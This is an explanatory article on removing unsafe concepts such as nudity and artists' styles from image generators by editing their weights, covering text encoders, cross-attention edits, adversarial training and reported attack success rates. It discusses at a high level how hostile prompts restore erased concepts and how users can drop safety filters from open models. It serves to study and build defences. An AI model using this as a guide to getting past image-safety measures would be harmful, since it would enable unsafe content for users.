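# Removing unsafe concepts from image generators by changing their weights, and why this fails for closed models

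## How a text-to-image model works and what access to its internals means

A text-to-image model is a set of neural networks that turns a written description into a picture. Developers train these models on very large collections of captioned images from the internet, and the models learn whatever those collections contain, including pornography and the styles of living artists. Concept removal, which researchers also call concept erasure or unlearning, means changing a model so that it no longer produces a chosen subject, style or kind of content. The unwanted item is called the target concept. Many methods redirect it to a harmless anchor concept, so that a prompt for a Van Gogh produces an ordinary painting instead.

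Removing a concept this way means changing the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds to a prompt. It therefore requires access to the weights. The company that owns a model has that access, but a customer who types prompts into a website does not, so whether concept removal "works" for a closed model depends largely on whether the company or a customer is attempting it.

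Researchers developed most of these methods on Stable Diffusion, a model from 2022. According to Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion with 🧨 Diffusers* (2022), it came from the research group CompVis, the company Stability AI and LAION, the organisation behind the training images. Three of its networks turn a prompt into an image: a text encoder, a denoiser and an image decoder. Newer models may have several text encoders or a different kind of network as the denoiser, as Hugging Face's *Diffusers documentation* notes, but the steps follow much the same order.

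### From the prompt to text vectors

Hugging Face's *Understanding pipelines, models and schedulers* uses the prompt "a photograph of an astronaut riding a horse". A program called a tokenizer splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with a number from a fixed vocabulary. The text encoder then turns each token into a vector, a list of 768 numbers. *The CLIP Model is Secretly an Image-to-Prompt Converter* (2023) describes the sequence as a start token at position 0, then the words, an end token, and padding up to position 76. The denoiser therefore always receives a table of 77 × 768 numbers, however short the prompt. The encoder processes words in context, so the vector for "horse" also contains information about the words before it. This makes removing a concept harder, because information about it can also be in the vectors for other words in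 the prompt.

The encoder comes from CLIP (contrastive language-image pre-training), a model that links pictures with text using a separate encoder for each. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced CLIP and trained it on 400 million image-text pairs. *Generative Models* (2026) describes how training computes the similarity of every image to every caption in a batch of N pairs, which gives an N × N table, and then adjusts both encoders so that the N true pairs score high and the mismatches score low. The only supervision is which caption belongs to which image, so CLIP can learn to represent nudity or Impressionism from captions that mention them, without anyone labeling these concepts separately.

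*High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced the design behind Stable Diffusion. In that paper, the text encoder and denoiser were trained together, but Stable Diffusion's developers took CLIP's already trained text encoder and kept it fixed, according to CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*. The text encoder therefore represents the meaning of "Van Gogh" as a vector, the denoiser has separately learned what image to produce from that vector, and a developer can change either network without changing the other.

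### From noise to an image

Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of an image, called the latent, rather than on its pixels. An autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress an image and restore it, reduces a 512 × 512 colour image from 786,432 numbers to 16,384, arranged as a 64 × 64 grid with four numbers at each point. Rombach and colleagues reasoned that most of the information in a digital image is detail that people barely perceive, so a model can do the computationally demanding part of its learning on the latent.

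Diffusion is the procedure for learning to produce such latents. During training, the developers take the latent of a real image and add random noise to it over many small steps, until nothing but noise remains. They train the denoiser to tell, from a noisy latent and its caption, what noise went in. The training loss, which the denoiser's weights must make as small as possible, is

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{z,\,c,\,\epsilon,\,t}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c)\rVert_2^2\,\right]$$

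Here $z$ is the latent of a training image and $c$ is the text vectors of its caption. The step $t$ sets how much noise to add, $\epsilon$ is the noise, drawn at random from a normal distribution, and $z_t$ is the latent after adding it. The denoiser $\epsilon_\theta$, with weights $\theta$, predicts the noise. The double bars with the square denote the sum of squared differences between the true and predicted noise, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over images, captions, noise samples and steps. The formula does not refer to any particular concept. The fine-tuning methods for concept removal mostly keep its form and replace the true noise with another target.

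To generate a picture, the software starts from a latent of pure noise. The denoiser predicts the noise in it, and a fixed formula called the scheduler uses that prediction to compute a slightly cleaner latent, which goes back into the denoiser for another round. Hugging Face recommends about 50 rounds. With 15, its example picture has visible faults in the astronaut's suit and the horse. After the last round, the decoder half of the autoencoder turns the latent into pixels.

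The prompt enters at every round, through layers called cross-attention. Xie, Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations*, a survey of removal methods, write the operation as

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V, \qquad Q=fW_Q,\quad K=cW_K,\quad V=cW_V$$

The rows of $f$ describe the image so far, one row per location, and the rows of $c$ are the text vectors. $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ are learned weight matrices. Multiplying by them gives each image location a query, and each text vector a key and a value. The product $QK^T$ scores how well each location's query fits each text vector's key. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the length of a key, keeps the scores in a workable range. Softmax then turns each location's scores into shares that add up to one, and the location receives a mixture of the values weighted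 by those shares. A patch where the horse is taking shape will draw heavily on the value for "horse".

In the first version of Stable Diffusion, the key and value matrices are the only denoiser weights that multiply the text vectors directly, and they make up a small part of the network. This makes them a convenient target for closed-form edits, which are weight changes that a developer calculates from a formula instead of training the model.

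The denoiser also stores some of what it has learned about a concept outside its cross-attention layers. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) generated two similar images of a car, from prompts with and without the word "car", and mapped where different layers contributed. Cross-attention's contribution depended on the word, but the self-attention layers, in which image locations exchange information, contributed to the car's features in both cases. Changing only cross-attention can therefore leave the model able to generate a concept from prompts that lead to it without naming it.

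### Classifier-free guidance

With no added guidance, a trained denoiser tends to match the prompt only loosely. An earlier remedy used a separate image classifier to push each step toward the requested content. In *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, Ho and Salimans (2022) got the same effect without the classifier by training one network to denoise both with and without a description, which they blanked out at random. CompVis dropped the text 10 percent of the time when training the later releases of Stable Diffusion version 1.

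At each round of generation the software then runs the denoiser on the prompt and again on an empty prompt, and combines the results:

$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \varnothing) + \alpha\left[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \varnothing)\right]$$

Here $\varnothing$ is the vectors of the empty prompt, $\tilde{\epsilon}$ is the noise estimate that the scheduler will use, and $\alpha$ is the guidance scale. With $\alpha = 1$ the empty-prompt terms cancel and there is no guidance. Stable Diffusion's default is 7.5, and a very high scale makes the images less varied. If for one of the 16,384 numbers the empty prompt gives 0.2 and the astronaut prompt gives 0.3, the guided estimate is 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.1 = 0.95, far above both. Ho and Salimans write the same formula as $(1+w)$ times the prompted estimate minus $w$ times the unprompted one, so their $w$ is $\alpha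 - 1$.

The bracketed term matters most for concept removal. It is the difference the prompt makes to the model's prediction, and it acts as a direction, so adding it moves the latent toward the described content and subtracting it moves the latent away. A developer who wants to train a concept out can compute that direction from the existing model, without new images or labels.

### Where a concept can be stopped

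A developer can intervene at five points along this route. The first is the training data, where the developer can leave out the unwanted images and train a new model on the rest. The second is the prompt, which a word list or a second model can reject or rewrite before it reaches the text encoder. Word lists are the weaker option, because a prompt can lead to nudity without using any explicit term. Many of the 4,703 prompts in the Inappropriate Image Prompts benchmark (I2P), a standard test set, contain no explicit terms.

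The text encoder is the third point. By changing its weights, a developer can move the vectors for the target concept close to those for the anchor, so that the denoiser never receives the original request. At the fourth point, the denoiser, the developer can change the weights so that the target concept's original vectors produce a different picture. The developer can also leave the denoiser's weights alone and steer it as it runs. Safe Latent Diffusion, which predates the first weight edits, does this by using the guidance formula to steer the image away from a list of unsafe concepts at each step. Last, a classifier can check the finished image. Stable Diffusion's release included one that replaces the image with a black rectangle when it detects sexual content.

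A filter is a separate component that withholds an image after the model has generated it. *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) objects to filters mainly because they leave the model's internal knowledge unchanged. Removal changes how the model turns words into a picture, so the same prompt produces a different image even without a filter.

Kim and Qi (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, use "concept erasure" more broadly, to include steering during generation and even some prompt filters. Xie and colleagues distinguish erasure from machine unlearning in the strict sense, which aims to undo the influence of particular training examples, for instance after a privacy request. Concept erasure has no such list of examples, since a model may have learned nudity or an artist's style from a large and unknown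 part of its data. Kim and Qi define the goal only by output, requiring that a prompt for the erased concept not produce an image typical of it. A model can meet that standard on every prompt tested and still retain most of what it learned about the concept.

### Who can reach the weights

White-box access is the ability to read and change a model's weights and its internal activations, the intermediate numbers that its networks compute while working on a prompt. Everyone has this access to an open-weight model, whose weights are available for download. Stable Diffusion's licence, for example, forbids deliberately producing illegal or harmful content, but it places no technical limit on what people can do with the downloaded weights.

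Black-box access means only sending prompts and receiving images. *SDXL* (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023) introduced a larger successor to Stable Diffusion, released its code and weights, and compared its results with those of "black-box" competitors. An outsider with black-box access can filter prompts before they reach the service or images after they leave it, but cannot edit a key matrix.

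Some services offer an intermediate level of access that allows limited tuning. The customer supplies example images, the host runs the training on its own machines, and the customer can then prompt the customised model but never receives its weights. The customer has some influence over the model's behaviour through the options the host provides, but cannot choose which layers to train or read the matrices that a closed-form edit needs as input.

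Access depends on who is using the model, so the same model can be a black box to its users and a white box to the company that built it. Only the owner of a proprietary model and the hosts it chooses can reach the weights, but the owner can still edit the denoiser and text encoder if the model's design suits the method.

### Why researchers turned to the weights

Interest in changing weights grew out of the release of Stable Diffusion in August 2022. CompVis wrote in the model card that the training dataset, LAION-5B, contains adult material and "is not fit for product use without additional safety mechanisms". The safety mechanism in the release was the image filter. On the download page for CompVis' *stable-diffusion-v1-4*, it has its own folder, safety_checker, next to the folders for the text encoder, the denoiser and the autoencoder. The generator can produce images without the filter,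 so anyone who runs the code can leave it out. Users can also leave out a prompt filter or steering on a machine they control.

Filtering the training data avoids that weakness but requires training a new model. For version 2, Stability AI trained one from scratch on images that had passed an automatic pornography detector. Its *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card* lists 200,000 hours of GPU time, or about a month on the 256 processors it names. (Gandikota and colleagues give 150,000 hours, the figure on the version 1 card.) Repeating that training each time someone discovers another unwanted concept is hardly practical.

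The result was also only a partial success. On the I2P prompts, Gandikota and colleagues counted 796 images with exposed body parts from version 1.4 and 417 from version 2.0. The filtering may not account for the whole drop, because version 2 also has a different text encoder, and retraining is too expensive for anyone to test each change separately. Users also reported that image quality had suffered.

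Gandikota and colleagues proposed ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion), one of the first fine-tuning methods for removing concepts, which needs only the concept's name and a thousand small training steps. They argued that developers could safely publish an edited model because the change is in the weights themselves. An edited model does lack a separate safety component that users could leave out. Whether it stays safe when people can retrain it after downloading is an empirical question, and Kim and Qi's 2025 survey devotes a section to attacks that bring erased concepts back.

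The argument is also much weaker when the model stays on a company's servers. Users cannot remove the filter from the code, so the owner has less reason to prefer a weight edit.

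## Removing a concept by changing the text encoder

Moving a target concept's vectors toward its anchor in the text encoder doesn't change the denoiser, which keeps everything it learned about the target. The encoder is smaller than the denoiser, so changing it takes less computation. But every prompt passes through the encoder, so an imprecise change can worsen images for prompts unrelated to the target.

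### Where the encoder holds a concept

The CLIP text encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.4 is a stack of 12 blocks. Each block has a self-attention layer, which adds information from earlier tokens to each token's vector, followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes each vector separately. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Basu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) used a technique called causal tracing to look for the layers that carry a concept.

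The technique runs the same prompt three times, for example "a dog in the style of Van Gogh". In the first run, the researchers record the model's normal activations. In the second, they add random noise to the vectors for "Van Gogh" before these enter the first block, and the style disappears from the picture. The third run keeps the noise but copies in the activations of one layer from the first run. If the style comes back, that layer carried enough information to produce it. To judge this at scale, the researchers used CLIP-Score, which measures how well an image matches a caption according to the CLIP model.

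They tested every layer this way on more than 1,200 captions about objects, styles, colours and actions. In the encoder, only the self-attention layer of the first block, at the last token of the subject ("Gogh"), brought the concept back. In the denoiser, many layers could bring it back, and which ones depended on whether the concept was a style, an object or something else. A developer who wants to change one small part of the model therefore has a good reason to start with the encoder.

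In *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2024), Basu, Rezaei and colleagues later found the same single layer in Stable Diffusion 2.1, but no such layer in SDXL, which combines two CLIP-type encoders, or in DeepFloyd, whose encoder is the language model T5. They concluded that the layer appears only when a model uses one CLIP encoder by itself.

Even with a single CLIP encoder, the first layer is not the only place where an edit can work. In *Erasing Concepts from Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Few-shot Unlearning*, Fuchi and Takagi (2024) tried to remove Snoopy by briefly training only the first self-attention layer, but the model still generated him. Training the MLPs throughout the encoder instead removed him. The size of the change may explain the first attempt's failure better than its location, because Fuchi and Takagi deliberately kept their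 changes small, and Snoopy was among the objects that Basu and colleagues edited by formula in the first layer.

*Diffusion Lens* (Toker, Orgad and colleagues, 2024) examined what the text encoder's layers contain by passing the output of intermediate layers to the denoiser and looking at the resulting pictures. For "A cake on a cloud", layer 8 gave a cake decorated with a cloud, layer 20 gave clouds as frosting, and only the final layer put the cake on the cloud. The paper describes the early layers as a "bag of concepts" because they contain the concepts but not the relations between them.

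"Diffusion Lens" tested Stable Diffusion 2.1 and DeepFloyd, whose text encoders have about twice as many layers as the one in Stable Diffusion 1.4. It found that CLIP builds up a single concept less gradually than T5. For a rare animal, the first recognisable picture from CLIP already looked much like the final one. So the evidence that meaning forms in the encoder's later layers is good for combinations of things and weaker for a single name such as "Van Gogh".

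### Calculating one new matrix

Since tracing pointed to a single layer, Basu and colleagues could edit it with a formula. Their method, Diff-QuickFix, changes only the layer's output projection, a matrix $W$ that multiplies each vector after the attention step. The developer supplies pairs of captions, one for the target ("Van Gogh") and one for the anchor ("painting"). For pair $i$, $k_i$ is the vector that reaches the matrix for the target, and $v_i$ is the vector that the original matrix $W_0$ produces for the anchor. The new matrix is the one that minimises

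$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert W k_i - v_i \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert W - W_0 \rVert_2^2$$

The first term moves the output for each target toward its anchor. The second keeps the new matrix close to the old one, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Setting the derivative to zero gives the answer directly:

$$W = \Big(\lambda W_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i k_i^{T}\Big)\Big(\lambda I + \sum_{i=1}^{N} k_i k_i^{T}\Big)^{-1}$$

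With a single pair and a vector $k$ of length one, this simplifies to $Wk = (v + \lambda W_0 k)/(1+\lambda)$. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, the new output for "Van Gogh" is 91 percent the anchor's output and 9 percent its own old output. The output for any vector at right angles to $k$ does not change. The edit's side effects therefore depend on how much the vectors of other words overlap with the target's, and the edit has little effect on a prompt that evokes the target through quite different vectors.

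The calculation takes less than a second, and Basu and colleagues report that it is 1,000 times faster than fine-tuning the denoiser. It can also handle many pairs at once. When they removed the styles of 50 artists in one edit, the average CLIP-Score between the images and the artists' names fell from 0.29 to 0.21. Applying the formula to the self-attention layers of the other 11 blocks did not remove the target concepts from the images, which is consistent with the tracing.

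The reported failures are what we would expect from the formula. Removing "Van Gogh" from the encoder did not stop the prompt "Starry night painting", which shares no word with his name, from producing his style. After the Eiffel Tower was redirected to the Taj Mahal, the tower still appeared in scenes of Paris. In both cases, the denoiser could still draw the target, and other words in the prompt led it to do so.

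### Training on examples

Fuchi and Takagi remove a concept using four images of it and no anchor. They keep the denoiser fixed and train the text encoder to increase the denoiser's prediction error on those images, which are paired with captions that name the concept. They update the encoder's last self-attention layer and the MLPs in all its blocks. Removal takes eight or ten training steps, two per pass through the four images, and finishes in seven to eight seconds.

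The model then replaces the concept with something similar. The Eiffel Tower became another kind of tower, Snoopy became a dog, and a banana became other fruit. The developer does not need an anchor but also cannot choose one. The loss has no natural stopping point because the error can always grow, so the result depends on ending the training in time.

Results varied with the concept. Snoopy and the Eiffel Tower disappeared from the generated images early in training, but the banana disappeared only at the end of the fifth epoch, and churches and parachutes still appeared after training. Fuchi and Takagi suggest that "church" covers such a large region of the encoder's vector space that a small shift stays inside it. When the method used two images instead of four, traces of the Eiffel Tower remained. Most of these results are images judged by eye, so they are better evidence that the method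 is fast than that it is reliable.

Four images and one name are clearly too little for a broad category such as unsafe content. Poppi, Poppi and colleagues (2023) built 165,000 training examples for *Safe-CLIP*. Each example contains a safe image and caption and an unsafe version of both. The unsafe versions cover 20 categories, including nudity, violence and drug use. A language model wrote the unsafe captions from the safe ones, so the two describe similar scenes and differ mainly in the unsafe part.

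Let $T_0$ be the original text encoder, $T$ the one in training, $s_i$ a safe caption and $u_i$ its unsafe version. Two of the losses on the text side are

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \cos\big(T(u_i),\,T_0(s_i)\big) \qquad\text{and}\qquad -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \cos\big(T(s_i),\,T_0(s_i)\big)$$

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way. Minimising the first loss moves the embedding of each unsafe caption to where the original encoder put its safe version. Minimising the second keeps the safe caption's embedding in place, so that a denoiser trained with the original encoder still works with the new one. Two further losses do the same between captions and images, using the contrastive approach from CLIP's original training.

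With this encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.4, the share of unsafe images fell from 35.7 to 22.2 percent on the I2P prompts and from 26.2 to 3.6 percent on captions from the researchers' own test set. The drop was probably larger on the test captions because they resemble the training captions. GPT-3.5 classified 79.1 percent of the captions in the researchers' dataset as unsafe, but only 13.9 percent of the I2P prompts. The encoder learned to redirect explicit wording but did much less about prompts that lead to unsafe images without such wording. The improvement on I2P is small for such a large dataset, and Kim and Qi name building that dataset as the main drawback of this approach.

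Safe-CLIP also assigns each unsafe caption one fixed safe target. Yousaf, Fioresi and colleagues (2025) found in *SafeR-CLIP* that these fixed targets distort the encoder's other representations. They instead redirect each unsafe concept to the closest safe alternative, which recovers up to 8 percent in zero-shot accuracy (how accurately CLIP classifies images without training on the task).

### Training against hostile prompts

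None of these methods includes prompts designed to get around the removal in its training. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, added them. At each step of their method, AdvUnlearn, the software first searches for a prompt that still brings the concept back, then updates the weights against that prompt. The update minimises

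$$\ell_{\mathrm{ESD}}(\theta, c^{*}) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde{c}}\left[\lVert \epsilon_{\theta}(z_t, t, \tilde{c}) - \epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t, t, \tilde{c}) \rVert_2^2\right]$$

where $c^{*}$ is the hostile prompt. The first term is the loss from ESD, which steers the noise prediction away from the target concept. The second protects quality. It takes ordinary prompts $\tilde{c}$, such as "a photo of" some everyday object, and penalises any difference between the predictions with the new weights $\theta$ and the original weights $\theta_0$. Zhang and colleagues used 243 such prompts, after a language model had removed any related to the target, and gave the term a weight $\gamma$ of 0.3 for nudity and 0.5 for styles and objects.

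They applied the losses to the denoiser and to the text encoder in turn to remove nudity, and ran the same hostile-prompt test on each. They also measured image quality with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares sets of generated and real images. A lower FID is better.

| Method | Network changed | Attack success rate | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Stable Diffusion 1.4) | none | 100% | 16.70 |
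| ESD | denoiser | 73.24% | 18.18 |
| ESD | text encoder | 3.52% | 59.10 |
| AdvUnlearn | denoiser | 64.79% | 19.88 |
| AdvUnlearn | text encoder | 21.13% | 19.34 |

ESD on the text encoder has by far the lowest attack success rate, but it is useless because the edit also ruins the model's ordinary pictures. Adding hostile prompts and the protective term to the encoder's training restores nearly all of the picture quality, with some loss of resistance to attacks. The same treatment helps the denoiser much less. For the Van Gogh style, the attack success rate was 2 percent, which again suggests that a style is easier to remove than nudity.

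Each step of this method takes about 79 seconds on one graphics card, so the full 1,000 steps take about 22 hours. A faster version with a cruder search for hostile prompts would need between three and four hours, and attacks against it succeeded 28.87 percent of the time on nudity.

### Changing the first block to move the output of the last

*Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (Lee, Kim and Hwang, 2026) combines the two findings about the encoder. Its method, HiRM, changes weights only in the first block, where tracing located the concept, but measures the result at the last block, where the full meaning is available.

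HiRM comes in two versions. HiRM-R steers the target toward random vectors, with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{R} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big\lVert h_t^{(L)} - c\,\hat{r}_t \big\rVert^2$$

and HiRM-S steers it toward vectors with a chosen meaning:

$$\mathcal{L}_{S} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big\lVert h_t^{(L)} - c\,s_t \big\rVert^2$$

Here $T$ is the number of token positions and $L$ is the number of blocks. The vector $h_t^{(L)}$ is the last block's vector at position $t$ for a prompt that names the target. The vector $\hat{r}_t$ is random and has length one, and $s_t$ is the last block's vector for the anchor. The coefficient $c$ scales the destination. Lee and colleagues set it to 500 for the random version, because its vectors would otherwise be very short, and to 1 for the semantic version.

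One pass of HiRM-S from "Van Gogh" to "painting" runs as follows:

1. The original encoder processes "painting", and the software stores the last block's vectors for all 77 positions. These are the $s_t$, and they stay fixed.
2. The encoder in training processes "Van Gogh", which gives the vectors $h_t^{(L)}$. In the first pass these are the same as the original encoder's.
3. The software computes the squared distance at each position. If the vectors had two numbers instead of 768, and a position held (0.9, 0.1) for "Van Gogh" and (0.2, 0.5) for "painting", the distance there would be 0.7² + 0.4² = 0.65. The average over all positions is the loss.
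4. Backpropagation traces the loss back through the eleven fixed blocks and gives the direction in which each weight of the first block should move to reduce it. Those weights then move a small step, at a learning rate of 0.00005.

For styles, Lee and colleagues trained for 30 epochs, and the only training text was the concept's name.

Comparing tokens by position is crude. If "Van Gogh" takes two tokens and "painting" one, the vector for "Gogh" moves toward that of the anchor's end token, which sits at the same position. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that steering all tokens equally is a limitation. It may also partly explain why HiRM-R, the random version, does somewhat more damage to other styles than HiRM-S. A token in this encoder takes in information only from earlier tokens, so the start token has the same vector in every prompt. In HiRM-S that vector already matches its target when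 training begins, but the formula for HiRM-R pulls it toward a random vector.

Nudity has no anchor as obvious as "painting". Lee and colleagues therefore compute a nudity direction by subtracting the vectors of prompts without nudity from the vectors of prompts with it. They then subtract this direction from the vectors of a nudity-related prompt and use the result as $s_t$.

The table below gives the reported results for nudity removal on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The hostile-prompt test uses 142 prompts tailored to each model with white-box access, and the last column gives the CLIP-Score on ordinary captions.

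| Encoder | Images with nudity, I2P prompts | Attack success rate | CLIP-Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.80% | 78.17% | 0.315 |
| Diff-QuickFix | 2.02% | 53.52% | 0.289 |
| HiRM-R | 0.96% | 22.54% | 0.304 |
| HiRM-S | 0.66% | 19.01% | 0.306 |

With one image for each of the 4,703 prompts, the drop from 17.8 to 0.66 percent means that the number of images with nudity fell from about 837 to 31. These figures cover only exposed body parts detected by the classifier NudeNet, not the violence or self-harm that other I2P prompts elicit. Poppi and colleagues counted all of these with two classifiers, which is why their starting point was 35.7 percent and why their result cannot be compared with this one.

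Of the 11 other methods that Lee and colleagues compared, four did slightly better than HiRM-S on I2P, with lower figures of 0.45 to 0.64 percent. Two of the four steer the model as it runs, without changing its weights. The other two do change weights, but their CLIP-Scores of 0.277 and 0.293 were well below HiRM's. HiRM's advantages are its balance between removal and retention and the small amount of memory it needs for training. Its loss needs no images, so the denoiser does not have to be in memory during training. Lee and colleagues measured 1.6 GB for HiRM, against 9.5 to 28.9 GB for six methods that fine-tune the denoiser.

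### Why nudity is harder than a style

For someone who only wants to remove a painter's style, Diff-QuickFix's one-second formula works as well as the newer HiRM-S. Lee and colleagues tested both on UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark of 51 styles and 20 kinds of object in which a classifier judges the images. With Diff-QuickFix, the target style was gone from 96.4 percent of the images that should have shown it, and the classifier still recognised 93.9 percent of the images in other styles. HiRM-S scored 96.2 and 92.7 percent on the same measures.

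Diff-QuickFix was less effective at removing nudity than styles, and it did more damage to images from ordinary prompts. On a subset of 931 I2P prompts, it lowered the share of images with nudity from 24.81 to 7.09 percent, while the CLIP-Score on ordinary prompts fell from 0.310 to 0.273. Lee and colleagues' explanation is that a style usually has a name, while nudity often emerges from a combination of cues such as posture and how much skin is visible.

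In the formula, each pair of captions changes the matrix along only one direction, so nine nudity-related terms change it along at most nine. A prompt that describes nudity in other words may have little in common with any of them. The list that Lee and colleagues used for all the methods also includes "bare" and "exposed", which appear in prompts about trees and brickwork, so redirecting those words also changes harmless pictures.

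When Lee and colleagues edited the first block more aggressively, training it to send its own output in random directions, nudity fell to 0.75 percent, but the CLIP-Score dropped to 0.187 and the pictures no longer followed their prompts. HiRM-R trains the same block but measures the loss at the end of the encoder. On the same prompts, its nudity rate was 2.47 percent and its CLIP-Score was 0.301. This comparison is the paper's best evidence for its central idea, since both versions train the same block toward random vectors and differ mainly in where they measure the loss.

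### Choosing the block, the anchor and the stopping point

A developer first chooses which part of the encoder to change. Changing the first block is enough to remove a style or an object, and Zhang and colleagues found that this held against hostile prompts. For nudity, they found that resistance to such prompts kept growing as they trained more layers, though images matched their prompts slightly less well. HiRM needs to change only the first block because of where it applies its loss. A developer who picks an ineffective block will notice that the target keeps appearing, as it did when Basu and colleagues edited later blocks.

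A loss applied at the wrong point is easier to miss, because the removal looks excellent and problems appear only with ordinary prompts. The choice of point matters even within the last block. HiRM-R left nudity in 2.47 percent of images when Lee and colleagues took the vectors from the attention layer's output projection, as they do in practice, and in 13.1 percent when they took them from the MLP.

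An anchor can be too close to the target or too far from it. Fuchi and Takagi ran another method with "impressionism" as the anchor for Monet's style, and the pictures still looked like Monets, presumably because impressionism includes him. A distant anchor removes the target, but the picture may no longer fit the rest of the prompt. If no sensible anchor exists, random vectors are an alternative. The strength of the push matters little in HiRM-R, which uses random vectors. With coefficients from 300 to 700, it left nudity in 1.2 to 2.5 percent of images.

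How long to train depends on the loss. HiRM-S moves the target toward a fixed anchor, so its steps shrink as the target gets closer. Lee and colleagues stopped after 15 epochs for objects and 25 for nudity. Fuchi and Takagi's reversed loss has no endpoint, so extra epochs keep pushing the encoder further from its original state, but stopping one epoch too early leaves a banana on the table in the generated image.

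Overtraining shows first in concepts similar to the one being removed. After Fuchi and Takagi removed the Eiffel Tower, the CLIP-Score for Tokyo Tower fell from 0.283 to 0.262, while the score for a triumphal arch fell only from 0.286 to 0.281. Developers should therefore test similar concepts regularly during training, since tests on unrelated prompts can miss the damage. Combining edits can also damage similar concepts. Lee and colleagues averaged six separately trained style removals into one encoder, which removed the six styles 88 percent of the time but left only 66 percent of images in other styles recognisable.

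### Installing an edited encoder

A developer installs an edited encoder by replacing the text encoder's file in a copy of Stable Diffusion, leaving the much larger denoiser unchanged. The edited file also works in other models that use the same text encoder, including the many customised versions of Stable Diffusion whose makers retrained only the denoiser.

A text encoder retrained to remove a concept can be moved to other models, but how well it works there varies. Zhang and colleagues trained an encoder on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and moved it, without further training, to version 1.5 and two customised models, DreamShaper and Protogen. The attack success rate for nudity fell from 96 to 16 percent on version 1.5, from 83 to 43 percent on Protogen, and only from 90 to 61 percent on DreamShaper. The customised models' denoisers differ more from the one used in training. A developer cannot assume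 that an attack success rate measured on one model will hold for another. Lee and colleagues also moved a HiRM encoder to Flux, a newer design with a second text encoder, where it had a smaller effect on the I2P prompts.

An edited text encoder is easy to install but also easy to replace. The denoiser is unchanged, so anyone with the files can restore the original model by putting the original encoder back. Lee and colleagues intend HiRM for "provider- or platform-controlled deployments", where users cannot access the encoder file.

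## Removing a concept by calculating new attention weights

A developer can keep the text encoder and calculate new key and value matrices for the denoiser's cross-attention layers, which read the text vectors. This takes only seconds, but the same matrices also process every other concept.

### Changing what a prompt implies

*Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov, 2023) introduced the first edit of this kind, called TIME (Text-to-Image Model Editing). It was designed to change what a model assumes when a prompt leaves out a detail, such as the colour of roses, rather than to remove a concept. TIME takes a source prompt, such as "a pack of roses", and a destination prompt, such as "a pack of blue roses". It pairs the vectors of the words that appear in both prompts and discards the vector for "blue". The edit keeps the colour because the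 destination prompt's vector for "roses" already includes it.

TIME then calculates key and value matrices that give each source word the keys and values of its partner. For each matrix, it minimizes the squared error for each pair plus $\lambda$ times the squared change in the matrix. Basu and colleagues later used an objective of the same form in the text encoder. Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 16 cross-attention layers, and their key and value matrices make up 2.2 percent of the model's parameters. Editing all of these matrices takes about 0.4 seconds on a consumer graphics card.

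Orgad and colleagues tested 104 such edits. An edit that makes dogs green should also make puppies green but leave cats unchanged. TIME produced the new attribute in 88 percent of images from the edited prompts and 69 percent of images from related ones. For neighbouring prompts that should not have changed, the share of images with the usual look fell from 90 to 68 percent. Raising $\lambda$ doesn't solve this, because it limits changes to the matrix equally in every direction, so more cats stay unchanged but fewer puppies turn green.

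### Adding a list of protected concepts

Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, let the developer name the concepts that should stay as they are. Their method, UCE, takes a set $E$ of target concepts and a set $P$ of protected ones. Each concept has a text vector $c$. For a target $c_i$, the desired output $v_i$ is whatever the old matrix $W_{\text{old}}$ produces for the anchor. The new matrix $W$ is the one that minimises

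$$\sum_{i \in E} \lVert W c_i - v_i \rVert_2^2 + \sum_{j \in P} \lVert W c_j - W_{\text{old}}\, c_j \rVert_2^2$$

The first sum is small when the targets produce the anchors' outputs, and the second is small when the protected concepts produce their old outputs. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to $W$ is zero:

$$2\sum_{i \in E} (W c_i - v_i)\,c_i^{T} + 2\sum_{j \in P} (W c_j - W_{\text{old}}\, c_j)\,c_j^{T} = 0$$

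Dividing by two and collecting the terms that contain $W$ on the left gives

$$W\Big(\sum_{i \in E} c_i c_i^{T} + \sum_{j \in P} c_j c_j^{T}\Big) = \sum_{i \in E} v_i c_i^{T} + W_{\text{old}}\sum_{j \in P} c_j c_j^{T}$$

Multiplying both sides by the inverse of the matrix in brackets then gives the answer:

$$W = \Big(\sum_{i \in E} v_i c_i^{T} + W_{\text{old}}\sum_{j \in P} c_j c_j^{T}\Big)\Big(\sum_{i \in E} c_i c_i^{T} + \sum_{j \in P} c_j c_j^{T}\Big)^{-1}$$

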